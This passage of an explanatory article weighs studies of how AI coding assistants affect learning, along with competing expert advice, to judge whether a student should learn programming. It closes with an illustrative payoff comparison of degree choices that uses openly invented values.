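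Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Both groups had the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. Both the summary and the paper describe the AI group's score as 17% lower, but it was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

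The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they had to fix their errors themselves. The group without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved the ideas behind Trio.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

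| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
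| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. So half of the AI group seem to have learned as much as they would have without it. The people who kept asking the AI for fixes were the slowest of all and learned the least.

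These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask about concepts may be better at learning new tools anyway. If so, copying their habits would help less than the table suggests. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no obvious difference.

Amodei's description, "deskilling in terms of writing code", doesn't quite fit the study. No question on the quiz required writing code, and the quiz measured how well people had learned a new skill rather than any loss of existing skills. Participants took it right after the tasks, so it can't show what they remembered a month later. Although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were learning a new tool, which is much easier than learning to program.

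Shen did the work on an Anthropic fellowship and Tamkin works at the company, but the result is unfavorable to AI coding tools. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require even less from the user.

### Students and coding agents

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to that prediction. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Some had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

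Students who used the agent built a better game in less time than the chatbot group, but understood their own code much less well. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code. Among students whose first version was equally good, the chatbot group did better.

Reviewing the agent's work seemed to help. The seven students who accepted its changes file by file got an average of 78% of the questions about their code right, compared with 62% for the six who moved on to their next request without reviewing the changes, which were then accepted automatically. But the careful reviewers had started out knowing more about web programming, and they still understood their code less well than the average student in the chatbot group. Most students preferred the agent anyway. One asked, "What's the point of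 learning all this", when AI could build it.

True beginners show a similar pattern. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 first-year students three exercises in the language C. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the exercises, and those with ordinary web search scored 69%. On questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Neither group had forgotten much, so the ChatGPT group must have taken in less while doing the exercises. Some questions were about details that a student could forget and still be able to program. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study of beginners in Python, in which AI improved their code and made no significant difference to what they remembered a week later.

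Outside programming, one careful experiment found that AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored about 7 percentage points higher on a test they took without it. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, though the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, but nobody broke them in the second session.

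The instructions may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's experiment. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told people to work as fast as possible and paid everyone the same. A student with an assignment due at midnight is probably more like Shen and Tamkin's participants. Most of the undergraduates who used AI worked with it, usually by asking it for explanations. The few who mainly had it write for them lost their advantage within a week.

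Fan (2026) compares many such trials in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and finds the same split. In one, about a thousand school pupils practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and did not detectably harm exam results. Fan concludes that the effect probably depends on whether the learner does the thinking, and that nobody can yet say whether AI is making people in general more or less skilled.

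*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied competitive programmers outside the laboratory and found that their practice style had changed in a way consistent with heavier use of AI. It couldn't show that AI caused the change.

All the programming experiments used models that are now well behind the best. Better models make fewer mistakes, which improves the program but gives learners fewer chances to work out why something went wrong. The evidence favours asking AI for explanations and hints, and trying to fix errors before asking for help. Teachers can encourage this, as *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in an introductory computer science course, found that brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning.

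### The competing advice

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who studied literature and worked as a journalist, told a conference in April that young people should avoid "rote programming". He recommended degrees that involve "synthesis across a whole variety of subjects", because he said the important thing is knowing which questions to ask. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The billionaire Anthropic cofounder who majored in literature*, adds that he pointed to the philosophers Anthropic employs. In September Fortune ran the remarks again as *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code*. The headline said that liberal arts degrees "will win", which is a stronger claim than any the article quotes from Clark.

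Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, has also defended the humanities. She and Clark benefit when people believe that AI can do technical work. Clark's career is a poor guide to what happens to literature graduates, because few of them co-found an AI company, and the presence of several philosophers at one firm doesn't show that other employers want to hire them.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, has said that "coding is practically solved" and that the job title "software engineer" will start to go away. He sells the tool that would make this happen. A job title can also disappear while people keep doing much the same work, as may have happened to many computer programmers in America.

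Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, is more encouraging. In October he stopped giving candidates coding tests because Claude now does better on them. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) says he has seen fairly new engineers overtake much longer-serving colleagues who are probably better coders. A newcomer once had to spend years gaining enough status for a company to risk money on her idea, but now she can build a working version over a weekend. He advises junior engineers to find out what their company is trying to achieve, choose one ambitious idea that would help, and show people a prototype.

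Rieseberg's evidence comes from people who already have jobs at leading technology companies. He says that his most effective colleagues succeed regardless of how well they do on coding tests, but all of them presumably know how to program. Similarly, height might not predict who plays best on a basketball team where everyone is over two metres tall. Rieseberg's experience is a good reason not to spend a year practising interview puzzles, but it is much weaker evidence about whether someone who can't program should learn.

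Andrew Ng, who worked with Dario Amodei at Baidu, has long defended learning to code. Willison (2025) quotes him calling advice against it harmful. Ng pointed out that programming became easier in the 1960s, when keyboards replaced punched cards, and that this made it a better time to start. In the same era, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon wrote that "computers will program themselves". Ng co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, so he has an interest in people wanting to learn. His argument also dates from March 2025, when coding agents were new. Simon's prediction was far too early, but it could be right today.

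The blogger Simon Willison emphasizes understanding more. In June he discussed an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI won't replace software engineers. They see three bottlenecks: deciding what to build, checking and taking responsibility for the result, and the deep understanding that both require. Willison said AI already helps him decide and check, but his value still depends on how well he understands the problem and the agents' solution. He also thinks coding experience helps people direct agents well even if it is a few years out of date, which is encouraging for anyone who learns to program and then works in another field.

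Opinion among working programmers is just as divided. In *The Software Engineers Are Freaking Out*, Gardner (2026) quotes Shawn, a developer with 20 years' experience, who says nobody should learn coding because "that's just done". The programming blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that the old route of learning just enough to get hired is closing, but that a proper computer science education matters more than it did five years ago.

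Some learners seem to agree with Shawn. In July Josh Comeau, who sells programming courses, said his latest course was on track to sell about a third as many copies as usual. He thought this was because people doubted that programming jobs would last, and also because AI could now tutor them for less.

### What they disagree about

Clark and Ng mean different things by programming. Clark seems to use "rote programming" to mean the routine work of turning a decision into code. Ng's keyboard example suggests that he would count easier ways of getting a computer to do something as programming, such as asking an agent. A biologist who uses Claude to build a program for her experiments is following both men's advice. Shawn also seems to use "coding" to mean the old job of writing code by hand, so his view that it is finished doesn't contradict Willison's view that understanding code is valuable.

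Rieseberg and Willison appear to disagree about experience, but Balepur and colleagues' results suggest how both could be right. With an agent, students who knew little about web programming built as good a first version as those who knew a lot, though they understood it less well. A manager who watches prototypes appear will therefore see newcomers catching up, while someone who has to maintain the program for years will see more of what those newcomers don't know.

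Other disagreements are about facts. Cherny and Dario Amodei expect AI to take over the understanding too, while Carson Gross, another programmer Willison quotes, can't easily imagine controlling complexity becoming less valuable than it is today. Agents still struggle with code that has to last, which supports Gross's view for now, but they could overcome this within a few years. Willison was describing what he contributes today, which isn't a prediction of how long it will be needed.

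Rieseberg and Adventures in Nodeland also disagree about whether beginners have opportunities. The fall in hiring of young developers supports the blog's view. Rieseberg may be right about what ambitious newcomers can do once somebody hires them, but he doesn't explain how the others would get hired.

### A student choosing a course in 2026

Suppose an 18-year-old started a four-year course in the summer of 2026 and will graduate in 2030. She had three options:

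- a narrow course in writing code with today's popular languages and tools;
- a computer science degree, which also covers algorithms, databases, networks and mathematics;
- a nursing degree with some programming courses added.

To compare them, give a year's pay for a software engineer with a computer science degree a value of 10. The other values below are invented too, and anyone can replace them with figures for their own country:

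| Choice | Yearly pay while companies need engineers | Yearly pay afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow coding course | 6 | 4 |
| Computer science | 10 | 5 |
| Nursing with programming | 7 | 7 |

AI has already taken over most of what the coding graduate learned, so she earns less than the computer scientist from the start. "Afterwards" means after employers stop needing software engineers, which could be years after a model can do the job. The nurse's pay stays the same because the example assumes AI doesn't replace her.

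The next table adds up pay from 2030 to 2040. In the first case, software engineering is automated within two years of coding, by 2028. In the second, that takes the full ten years, until 2036, so a 2030 graduate has six years in the profession.

| Choice | Engineers needed until 2028 | Until 2036 | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow coding course | 40 | 52 | 60 |
| Computer science | 50 | 80 | 100 |
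| Nursing with programming | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Nursing with programming does best if AI takes over engineering within two years of taking over coding, and computer science does best in the other two cases. The computer scientist can end up at most 20 behind the nurse, while the nurse can end up 30 behind the computer scientist. With these values, the two degrees break even if companies need engineers until 2034, four years after the student graduates.

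The narrow course ranks last in every case because it mainly prepares her for the work that AI took over first. It would look better if it were short and cheap. Six months of coding lessons could be a sensible addition to another degree, much as programming is in the nursing option, but four years is a long time to spend on them.

Fairly small changes in the assumptions can reverse the choice between the other two:

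The example assumes that every computer science graduate gets a first job as an engineer. If only half do and the rest earn 5 a year, average pay while companies need engineers falls to 7.5. Computer science then yields 65 in the ten-year case, less than nursing. In the case where companies always need engineers, it still leads nursing, but by 5 instead of 30.

Whether a computer science degree is worthwhile depends a lot on whether employers in other fields value it. If a computer scientist can earn 7 a year outside software, perhaps by teaching mathematics, the degree never does worse than nursing.

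The comparison depends on nursing pay holding up. AI could reduce demand for nurses, or displaced programmers could move into nursing and push down pay. If a nurse earned only 5 a year, the two degrees would tie at 50 in the two-year case, and computer science would come out ahead in the other cases.

If AI takes over software engineering as well as coding by 2028, she will find out halfway through her degree. Suppose she then starts a four-year nursing degree and graduates in 2032. By 2040 she will have earned 56, compared with 50 if she had finished computer science, but she will have paid for two extra years of study. Computer science is less risky at a college that lets students switch degrees without starting again.

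The numbers also don't measure whether she would enjoy the work. Someone who faints at the sight of blood, for example, shouldn't choose nursing because of figures in a table. The calculation would also be different for a student who already has a place on a free course, or whose parents can't support her for four years.

The values for computer science apply only if she learns what the course teaches. If she lets an agent do four years of assignments, she may get excellent marks and still be unable to tell why the clinic's reminders show the wrong time. She would then have paid for a computer science degree but be worth little more to an employer than the graduate of the narrow course.
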